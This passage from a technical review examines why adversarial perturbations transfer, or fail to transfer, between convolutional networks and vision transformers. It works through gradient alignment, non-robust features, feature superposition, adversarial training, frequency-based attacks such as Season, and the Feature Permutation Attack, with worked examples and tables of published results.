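An image with four pixels is enough to see how it works. Take $g=(3,-2,1,-1)$ and $h=(1,-1,-0.5,0.5)$.

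| Pixel | $g$ | $h$ | Change to the pixel | Effect on the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | $+\epsilon$ | $+1.0\epsilon$ |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | $-\epsilon$ | $+1.0\epsilon$ |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | $+\epsilon$ | $-0.5\epsilon$ |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | $-\epsilon$ | $-0.5\epsilon$ |

The target's loss rises by $1.0\epsilon$, one third of the possible $3.0\epsilon$. The two networks' gradients have opposite signs at pixels 3 and 4, so changing those pixels undoes half of the gain from the other two. Transfer is proportionally stronger in the reverse direction, where a perturbation made from the signs of $h$ raises the surrogate's loss by $3\epsilon$, three sevenths of the possible $7\epsilon$.

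Many studies measure alignment with the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $h$, which here is $4/\sqrt{37.5}$, or about 0.65. Demontis and colleagues show that the cosine equals the share of the possible gain an attack gets when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An attack under that limit would put most of its change on pixels 1 and 2, where the surrogate's gradient is large and the networks agree. The sign attack changes all four pixels equally and gets only a third of the possible gain, so the cosine is an imperfect guide to its gain.

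A transferred perturbation can change the target's label even if it has only a small share of the effect of a white-box attack. Suppose a white-box attack on the target needs a budget of only 0.5/255. If the loss stayed linear, a perturbation with one thirty-second of that attack's effect would succeed at 16/255. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the target's gradient as well as its alignment with the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies when the network is retrained on a new sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may reach a peak in the loss that other networks don't have.

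They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more transferable attacks. Vision transformers didn't exist yet, so none were tested. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten explanations of transfer, including gradient similarity. All the supporting experiments it lists used convolutional or plain feed-forward networks as targets.

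### Where the linear picture fails

The approximation leaves out curvature. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j H_{ij}$, where $H_{ij}$ measures how the target's gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. This term grows with the square of the budget, so it matters far more at 16/255 than at 1/255.

Attacks with many steps cause a further problem because the final perturbation depends on the surrogate's gradients at every step, while $g$ at the clean image describes only the first. In Dong and colleagues' Inception tests, extra steps lowered transfer. If both losses were linear, the gradients would never change and extra steps would make no difference.

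Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest case for a CNN and a ViT. They reduced each network's gradient to a map with +1 where it is clearly positive, −1 where it is clearly negative and 0 where it is close to zero, then took the cosine between the maps. The average cosine was near zero for pairs of ordinary classifiers. That fits the 3.0% success rate of PGD from ResNet-50 to ViT-B at 16/255, but not the 65.0% success rate of OPS. Both tests used the same two networks, with the same gradients at the clean images, so poor alignment of those gradients can't rule out a perturbation that works on both networks.

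*FlyHack* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in networks for motion vision. Among CNNs of the same size trained from different random starts, the mean gradient cosine was slightly negative (−0.08), yet half the perturbations transferred at a fixed budget. Models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system had a higher mean cosine, 0.14, and 61% of their perturbations transferred. When the researchers scaled the perturbations separately for each source model, the order reversed, with 15% transferring among the fly models and 29% among the CNNs. Gradient alignment on clean images therefore didn't reliably predict even which group would show more transfer.

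### Predictive but fragile features

None of this explains why separately trained networks should have similar gradients in the first place. The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done their worst:

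$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if some perturbation within the budget can make it stop predicting the label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. If two networks learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation that alters those patterns will affect both.

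Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

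The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The wrong classes were chosen at random, so even a little robust evidence that the perturbations added for the new label could have raised this accuracy. A second version therefore gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so that anything the network learned from the visible object would lower its test accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

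Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer. They trained five architectures on the second kind of dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones whose standard versions were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. They also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a network can't learn to classify. So fragile features can't explain every adversarial example, though they may explain many of those that transfer.

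These features also seem to depend on how a network is trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are nearly useless to networks trained by three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. It also reports that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained by different methods. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

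If a CNN and a ViT share fragile features, a targeted perturbation should sometimes produce the attacker's chosen label on both. In the February benchmark, L2T produced the chosen label on ViT 41.5% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured 10.6% for OPS from ResNet-50 to ViT-B at 16/255. With a thousand classes, both rates are far above chance, so the two families must share some class-specific features. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), which tested eight ViTs and seven CNNs, also suggests that the features the two families extract differ less than people might suspect.

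Ordinary attacks mostly do not exploit what the networks share. Targeted PGD run on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label 99.4% of the time on ResNet-50 itself but 0.0% of the time on both ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, so this failure is not specific to transformers. The relabelling experiment would be a more direct test. It would train a ViT on images perturbed and relabelled with a ResNet-50, then measure how well the ViT classifies clean photographs.

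### How networks pack their features

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions for those features are not all at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition. It has a cost, because activating one feature partly activates others. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length one) and strength $a_i$, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

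where the sum is interference from the other features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference, and that they transfer between networks that pack their features in a similar way.

They first released this work in October 2025, with an artificial task in which they could control the packing. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one block per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. For an attack that favours class $k$ over class $j$ with a limit on Euclidean length, the best perturbation is

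$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

A number that is evidence for a third class will therefore also change if that class's direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

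Researchers tested transfer by varying which classes tended to be active together in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features at different angles, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, the angles were partly the same and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Only the angles between features matter here, because rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change any product $v_i\cdot v_j$ and therefore doesn't change the best perturbation. However, the researchers changed the geometry by changing the data, which could have affected transfer in other ways.

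Stevinson and colleagues also looked for the same mechanism in small ViTs. For each attack, they compared the change in each uninvolved class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to pass its features through a two-dimensional layer, but 0.16 when that layer had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the effect was strongest in a much less accurate classifier. Strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer.

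ViTs trained from different random starts had similar class directions, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. A CNN trained on the same images might well arrange its classes in the same way, but that wouldn't be enough for transfer. In the artificial task, each input number is evidence for the same class in every network, but a CNN and a ViT may find their evidence for "dog" in different pixel patterns, such as patterns at different spatial frequencies. Their pixel gradients would then differ even if their class directions matched perfectly. The researchers did not test transfer from CNNs to ViTs.

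### Shared data and pretraining

Networks may also resemble each other because they learned from the same images. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated this from architecture by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces. Half were CNNs (ResNet34, EfficientNet-B4 or Xception) and half were transformers (ViT-B/16 or small versions of DeiT and Swin). Each was pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition, then trained on one of five sets of manipulated images.

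The researchers used each detector in turn as the surrogate, perturbing 2,000 fake images with a budget of 8/255 to try to make the other detectors, the targets, accept them as real. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and CW-EOT, which averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly, and compared pairs of detectors that matched in their other properties. The table shows how many percentage points attack success rose when the surrogate and target shared each property.

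| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family only (both CNNs or both transformers) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. Under both attacks, being from the same family raised success less than sharing pretraining did. The family effect is still considerable relative to the average success rates, which were only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

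The experiment is limited evidence about ImageNet classifiers. It has only two classes, so changing the label and reaching a chosen label are the same thing. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration once and did not measure gradients, so better alignment is only a possible explanation of their results. Some of the pretraining effect may also come from shared weights, since detectors with the same architecture and pretraining probably started from the same checkpoint.

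Shared pretraining was not sufficient for high transfer in the 2021 matrix. The ViTs and the BiTs both had large-scale pretraining, yet examples from BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-B/16 less than half as often as examples from ResNet-50, which had no such pretraining. In the other direction, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled BiT-50x1 slightly less often than they fooled ResNet-50. BiT-50x1 was a poor surrogate for other CNNs too, so these figures don't rule out an effect of pretraining.

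### Architecture and adversarial training

Networks with different architectures can compute the same things. Mahmood and colleagues repeat an earlier proof that self-attention can imitate a convolution. In the proof, each head attends only to the position at one fixed offset from the current one, and its value matrix supplies the filter weight for that offset, so nine heads are enough for a 3-by-3 filter. The proof does not show that trained ViTs do anything similar, which would have to be tested by experiment.

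Conversely, two networks with the same architecture can behave very differently. In the July study, few perturbations transferred between the ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and the fewest transferred to the adversarially trained one. Gradient alignment may explain both results. The gradient maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks were almost unrelated, so alignment was poor in both directions. Adversarial training also makes a network's loss less sensitive to changes in the input pixels, so the same weak alignment raises the loss less when the adversarially trained network is the target.

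*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) examined how adversarial training of the surrogate affects transfer. It covered 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The transfer test used both versions of four small surrogate architectures (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger target architectures (seven CNNs and ViT-B/16), for a total of eight surrogates and 16 targets. The attack, MIG, adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 ImageNet images.

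They measured the target's accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer. Averaging their results for each kind of pair gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Surrogate → target | Clean images | Standard surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → standard ViT | 83.8 | 52.4 | 34.7 |
| CNN → adversarially trained ViT | 68.2 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT → standard CNN | 77.5 | 41.1 | 34.3 |
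| ViT → adversarially trained CNN | 63.8 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| CNN → standard CNN | 77.5 | 27.3 | 22.2 |

If the attack never corrects a mistake the target already makes, the first row corresponds to a rise in the transfer rate from about 37% to 59%. Adversarial training of a CNN surrogate lowered the standard ViT's accuracy on the adversarial images by nearly 18 points and that of standard CNNs by only 5, so it helped most where ordinary transfer was weakest. From ViT-Tiny to standard CNNs, the benefit was about 7 points overall, but almost 12 on ResNet-152 and little more than 1 on EfficientNetV2-L. From ViT-Tiny to the standard ViT-B/16, adversarial training made transfer slightly worse, leaving the target's accuracy at 39.5% instead of 33.9%.

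Awad and colleagues' design has two limitations. They trained the adversarial versions themselves but downloaded the standard ones, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results. They also trained with perturbations of only 2/255 but attacked with 16/255. Their adversarially trained ViT-B/16 already falls to 7.8% accuracy under a direct PGD attack at 5/255, so it had little robustness left at the 16/255 used in the transfer test.

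Wang, Zheng and colleagues used plain PGD at 4/255 to test transfer between adversarially trained models. Images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 8.4% of the time, and images crafted on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 7.4% of the time. These rates are low partly because direct attacks on the same targets succeed only 42.0% and 32.2% of the time, respectively. As a share of direct success, the transfer rates are 20% and 23%. The shares between the two adversarially trained CNNs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, are 10% and 21%, so in this small set of models, switching between CNNs and transformers did not visibly reduce transfer.

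Some perturbations probably carry over because adversarial training makes networks rely on similar parts of the image. The gradient maps of adversarially trained classifiers were positively correlated, including between CNNs and transformers, and concentrated on the objects in the image. In an example from Awad and colleagues, a standard DenseNet121 relied on the texture of an ostrich's feathers, while the adversarially trained version relied on the bird's head, body and legs.

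Other researchers have found the same convergence in studies that did not measure transfer. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) finds that adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs come to ignore many of the same changes to an image. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with different architectures were highly consistent with one another but much less similar to ordinary networks.

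The convergence is incomplete. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that as networks become more robust, their internal mechanisms grow more alike but their predictions on ordinary images agree less. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that adversarially training the surrogate with small perturbations improves transfer, while training it with large ones reduces transfer.

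The best surrogate also depends on how the target was trained. Djilani and colleagues found that the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was adversarially trained. Using adversarially trained surrogates against such targets raised success by an average of 6.49 percentage points, which is small compared with LGV's drop.

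## Why many perturbations are lost between the families

A perturbation made on an ordinary CNN usually loses much of its effect when the target model is a ViT. Researchers have proposed two main causes. The first is that a CNN's gradient may contain more fine detail (high spatial frequencies) than a ViT's, so much of the perturbation goes into detail that matters less to the ViT. The second is that a convolution combines neighbouring positions, while self-attention can combine any two patches. Both ideas have led to attacks that alter the suspected property in a CNN surrogate, and researchers then measure whether more adversarial examples fool a ViT.

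### Fine and coarse detail in the gradient

A Fourier transform splits an image, or a gradient of the same size, into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe changes that stretch over many pixels, such as a gradual shadow or the overall shape of a large object. High frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next, such as those in fur, fabric and sharp edges.

In *Season* (August 2026), Wang, Gao and Xu measured high-frequency and low-frequency energy in the loss gradients of two ImageNet models. The ratio of high to low was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. If the two bands cover the whole spectrum, high frequencies hold about 64% of the energy in the CNN's gradient and 47% in the ViT's. The researchers attribute the difference to CNNs relying on local texture and ViTs on overall shape.

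The sign step can make the imbalance worse. For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the gradient $(3,-1,3,-1)$, which is a constant 1 plus an alternating pattern of $\pm2$. An ordinary attack follows only the signs, $(+,-,+,-)$, so it keeps the alternating pattern and loses the constant part.

### How Season changes the attack

Season is a wrapper around an existing attack. It takes the gradient $g$ that the attack computes at each step and splits it with a Gaussian blur $K_\sigma$, which is 5 pixels wide with $\sigma=1$:

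$$g^L = K_\sigma * g,\qquad g^H = g-g^L .$$

For the row above, the blur leaves roughly $(1,1,1,1)$ as the coarse part, and the fine part is $(2,-2,2,-2)$. Season rescales the two parts, keeps a separate momentum total for each, and takes a sign step of size $\alpha$ with each. The steps add up to $(2,0,2,0)\,\alpha$, which raises the pixels by $\alpha$ on average, whereas the ordinary attack leaves their average unchanged.

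Season computes a saliency map once, on the clean image, by averaging the absolute loss gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel. From this map it builds a mask that multiplies the fine gradient by 1 at the 15% of pixels with the lowest saliency and by 0.7 everywhere else. The mask is meant to shift fine noise towards the background and leave the object to the coarse part of the perturbation, although a smooth area inside the object can also have low saliency.

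Under the published equations, the mask should have almost no effect. It multiplies each pixel's fine gradient by a positive number that stays fixed across steps. This scales the pixel's momentum total without changing its sign, and the attack uses only the sign. The mask did change the results, so the code may apply it somewhere else, perhaps after the sign step.

Finally, Season removes any overlap between the accumulated fine perturbation $\delta^H$ and the coarse one $\delta^L$ by an orthogonal projection:

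$$\hat\delta^H=\delta^H-\frac{\langle\delta^H,\delta^L\rangle}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2}\,\delta^L .$$

Suppose that the coarse perturbation is $\delta^L=(1,1,1,1)$ and the fine one is $\delta^H=(1,-1,-1,-1)$. Their sum is $(2,0,0,0)$, whose average is 0.5, half that of $\delta^L$ alone. Their inner product is $-2$, so the projection adds half of $\delta^L$ to $\delta^H$, and the sum becomes $(2.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, whose average is 1 again. When the inner product is positive, the same formula removes a part of $\delta^H$ that reinforced $\delta^L$. After the projection, Season clips the sum to the perturbation budget.

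### Season's results

Wang, Gao and Xu added Season to eight attacks that used ResNet-50 as the source model and tested them on eight target models. The average success rate rose by 6.6 percentage points. The momentum attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 rose from 29.3% to 34.8%.

Two of the eight attacks, SI and TI, account for more than half of the average gain. SI, which averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales, gained 16.0 points, and TI, which smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, gained 15.5. The other six gained 3.6 points on average. Without Season, SI and TI both scored lower than the plain momentum attack, so they may have run without momentum. If so, adding Season introduced both momentum and the frequency split.

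The gains were much smaller in the paper's check with five CNN surrogates, two budgets (8/255 and 16/255) and two base attacks. Across these 20 settings, the gains averaged about 1.1 points and ranged from −0.6 to 3.6. Both negative results came from DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, at the larger budget. The choice of base attacks explains part of the drop from 6.6 points, since DI and the momentum attack had gained only 1.0 and 4.1 points in the main experiment. But the momentum attack from ResNet-50 at 16/255 also gained less in the check (2.2 points), which used smaller steps and fewer images.

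The ablation is more informative about the cause. It used the momentum attack on 1,024 images, with these success rates in percent:

| Added to the momentum attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.5 | 29.9 |
| Split | 89.7 | 33.9 |
| Split and mask | 91.8 | 34.8 |
| Split and projection | 91.4 | 36.1 |
| All three | 93.2 | 35.1 |

The split alone raised success on ViT-B/16 by 4 points and left ResNet-101 almost unchanged, as the frequency explanation predicts. The mask helped mainly against the CNN. On ViT-B/16 it changed success by only about one point, up without the projection and down with it. Each change is roughly ten images and could be chance, so these results don't clearly show that moving fine noise away from salient areas helps to fool a ViT.

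Even the 4-point gain might come from taking two sign steps per iteration instead of one. A pixel can then move twice as far in each iteration, so more pixels may end up at the edge of the budget. A good control would split the gradient into two parts unrelated to frequency and take a sign step with each.

Removing fine detail alone doesn't seem to work. In the *Season* tests, TI fooled ViT-B/16 29.3% of the time, the same as the momentum attack, but did worse than that attack on VGG-19 (64.7% against 77.4%) and on Swin (31.6% against 45.7%). *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) compared TI with the plain iterative attack at a budget of 8/255 and found that smoothing raised success on ViT-B only from 4.4% to 5.2%. If the frequency explanation is right, a successful attack apparently needs more coarse structure, and blurring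 a CNN's gradient isn't enough to produce it.

### Which frequencies each network is sensitive to

Several studies have measured frequency sensitivity directly with white-box attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on each network and filtered the perturbation before adding it to the image. One filter kept only the lowest frequencies and another kept only high ones. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

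| Network | Clean images | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

Coarse noise reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and the ResNet by similar amounts. Fine noise reduced the ResNet's accuracy by about 74 points and the ViT's by about 42. The low-frequency filter let through only about 2% of the frequency components, so these results don't support a fair comparison of coarse and fine noise within one network. Fine perturbations still affect ViTs, so it is too strong to say that ViTs ignore texture.

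The hybrid network, which has the transformer layers of ViT-B/16 but receives its patches from a ResNet, was nearly as fragile under fine noise as the pure CNNs. This sensitivity seems to depend heavily on how a network's first layers process the image, regardless of the layers that follow.

Shao and colleagues also suggest why adversarial examples transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. They think fine patterns are more specific to a single model. Because a ViT surrogate is less sensitive to these patterns, they expect its perturbations to depend more on features that other networks share. Filtering the perturbations before transferring them would test this.

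Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked images by changing their Fourier transforms, which represent each image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Direct changes to pixels were the strongest attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while changes to the phase were the strongest on ViTs and Swin-B. Limiting the phase attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective on ResNet-50, but this was the weakest version of the phase attack on ViT-B.

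The ResNet-50 result is odd because an attack that can change any frequency could change only the high ones. The unrestricted search must have missed a better solution, so these comparisons partly measure how easily the optimizer finds an attack.

Kim and colleagues also combined the phase of one photograph with the magnitude of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these images to the class of the photograph that supplied the phase, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Phase largely determines where the edges in an image lie, so this result supports the idea that ViTs depend more on spatial layout. However, a DeiT trained with a CNN teacher behaved more like the ResNets than a DeiT trained without one did, so training matters too.

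In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They removed the high frequencies from clean and adversarial versions of the images, then gradually restored them. For CNNs, accuracy on clean and adversarial images was nearly identical when only low frequencies were present, and the gap grew as higher frequencies were restored. For ViTs, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies.

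They also tested adversarially trained CNNs, where the low and middle frequencies already contributed to the attack. Training can therefore shift a CNN's weak points towards coarser structure. This may be one reason Awad and colleagues found that adversarially training CNN surrogates helped most against standard ViTs.

Evidence from ViT surrogates is harder to fit into a simple division between fine and coarse perturbations. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) slightly blurs the image at every step of an attack on a ViT and also rescales the gradient of each token. High frequencies made up 45% to 47% of its perturbations, compared with 53% to 56% for the earlier attack ATT. Yet average success on four ordinary CNNs rose from 67.6% with ATT to 74.4% with *TESSER*. If CNNs were vulnerable mainly to fine noise, smoother perturbations should have fooled them less often. The blur was only one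 of several changes, however, so it may not have caused the gain. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) strengthens middle and low frequencies, but it was still notably less successful when the targets were CNNs.

### Texture, local shape and downsampling

The claim that CNNs rely on texture comes largely from an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. CNNs tended to label these images by texture, while people tended to label them by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture had an advantage because it also filled the background, and that it carried pieces of outline from the original object.

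They instead removed one kind of information at a time from the images and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces.

| Network | Accuracy kept without texture (%) | Accuracy kept with local shape disrupted (%) |
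|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 62 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 24 |
| ViT | 92 | 64 |
| Swin | 91 | 71 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture came close to the ViT on both tests. EfficientNet, a more recent CNN, remained very dependent on local shape, so better training doesn't always remove the difference.

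This weakens the interpretation of Season's frequency measurement, but not the measurement itself. High frequencies include both texture and the sharp edges that define local shape, so a ratio of 1.75 doesn't distinguish between them. The ratio may also differ for a ResNet-50 with modern training. If it were close to the ViT's and transfer were still poor, frequency would be an unlikely explanation.

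Some of the fine detail may have little to do with what a CNN has learned. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced it to the operations that shrink a CNN's feature maps. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, so backpropagation sends the gradient to that position and gives its neighbours zero. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly. High-frequency energy jumped at the pooling steps of a ResNet-50 even before training, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it.

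Convolutions that move two pixels at a time have a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels and a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2-by-2 block and 1 at the rest, so it forms a regular fine pattern even though the image has no texture.

Muzellec and colleagues regard this fine detail as noise, because removing it hardly changed how well the gradient predicted the network's response to a small change in the image. But it matters to an attacker, since the fine part of a perturbation did most of the damage to the ResNet in Shao and colleagues' tests. A pattern tied to one network's pooling grid would still do little against a network that divides the image differently. An experiment could distinguish this explanation from the texture account by changing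 only the pooling layers of a CNN surrogate and measuring transfer to a ViT.

### Local features and long-range mixing

Wu and Luo argue that CNN surrogates produce poor attacks on ViTs because convolutions, especially in early layers, cannot relate distant parts of an image. Their Feature Permutation Attack, from March 2025, tries to supply the missing connections by moving values around inside the CNN. If $X_k$ is channel $k$ of a feature map with $C$ channels, the attack replaces it with

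$$\mathbf{P}(X_k)=\begin{cases}\pi X_k & \text{if } k\le\gamma C,\\ X_k & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ rearranges the positions in the map and $\gamma$ is the share of channels it may affect. A second setting, $p$, is the probability that the rearrangement takes place. At every iteration, the attack draws a new rearrangement, runs the image through the altered network, backpropagates the loss through the same rearrangement and takes an ordinary sign step. The method adds no weights and almost no computing time.

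FPA has two versions, FPA-R and FPA-N. FPA-R shuffles all positions in a map at random, so a value can move from one corner to another. It acts after the fifth convolutional block, with $\gamma=0.3$ and $p=0.2$. FPA-N swaps each value with one of its four direct neighbours. It acts after the second block, with $\gamma=0.6$ and $p=0.5$.

Wu and Luo tested both on 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. Averaging their success rates over each kind of target model gives these results, in percent:

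| Attack from ResNet-50 | Seven CNNs | Four transformers | Three MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| DI | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| LinBP | 55.4 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
| FPA-R | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| FPA-N | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

Wu and Luo report average gains of 8 to 26 percentage points on transformers and MLPs (networks that mix patches with fully connected layers instead of self-attention). The gains for single targets in their tables range from about 8 to 24 points. The method can also be combined with other attacks. For example, adding FPA-N to the momentum attack raised success on ViT-B from 6.8% to 28.0%.

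These gains are large, but they do not establish that a lack of reach was the problem. Changing a surrogate alters several things at once, and a higher transfer rate shows only that the changes helped in combination. The proposed cause becomes more credible if the intervention helps mainly where that cause should matter, and if strengthening the intervention increases the gain.

The evidence on the first of these tests is mixed. FPA-N raised success by 26 points on other CNNs and by only 21 points on transformers, although CNNs should already share plenty of convolution-like features with the surrogate. In relative terms, transformers gained far more, with success rising to almost six times its previous level. FPA-R supports the reach account better, since it did worse than DI and LinBP on CNNs but better than both on transformers.

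Swapping neighbours worked much better than shuffling the whole map, although it moves information only a short distance. This is evidence against longer reach as the source of the benefit. In the ablation, FPA-R did well only when it affected a small share of the channels, and it worked better in late layers than in early ones. By the late layers, ordinary convolutions have already combined information from much of the image, so long-range shuffling should add the least there. Wu and Luo explain that a random shuffle destroys the structure of the features, especially in large early maps. That is plausible, but it means the experiment cannot separate the benefit of longer reach from the harm of scrambling.

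The reach account also has difficulty explaining the results for Swin. Swin's self-attention covers only small windows, so by that account adversarial images made on a CNN should fool it more often than they fool a plain ViT. They did in the February benchmark, but in Wu and Luo's tests the iterative attack fooled Swin-B only 5.0% of the time, about as rarely as ViT-B. FPA-N raised both rates to around 25%.

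Random variation may explain more of the gain. Because FPA changes the surrogate at every step, the perturbation has to work on many slightly different networks and is less likely to overfit one of them. Wu and Luo mention this effect as a reason for better transfer between CNNs, but it is not specific to CNN targets. Neighbour swaps also spread the gradient over nearby positions, which links the method to the frequency account. However, TI, which smooths the gradient directly, gained less than one point on ViT-B in the same experiments.

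A control could add the same amount of random change to the features without moving anything between positions, for example by rescaling random channels. If attack success on ViTs rose just as much, longer reach would not be needed to explain the result. A second test could compare the surrogate's gradients with the ViT's before and after the permutation. If longer reach is the explanation, the gradients should be better aligned afterward.

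## Whether the two families rely on the same image regions

Some attacks on a CNN use the CNN's attention map to decide where to perturb the image. This is likely to help against a ViT only if the highlighted regions matter to the ViT too. The evidence on this conflicts, partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways.

### Measuring agreement

One common measure scales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the cells at or above a cut-off $\eta$. For a CNN's map $C$ and a ViT's map $V$, the overlap is the number of cells that both maps keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps:

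$$O(\eta)=\frac{|\{C\ge\eta\}\cap\{V\ge\eta\}|}{|\{C\ge\eta\}\cup\{V\ge\eta\}|}.$$

Suppose the two maps of one image are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.7&0.4\\0.8&0.5&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.7&1.0\\0.3&0.5&0.8\\0&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

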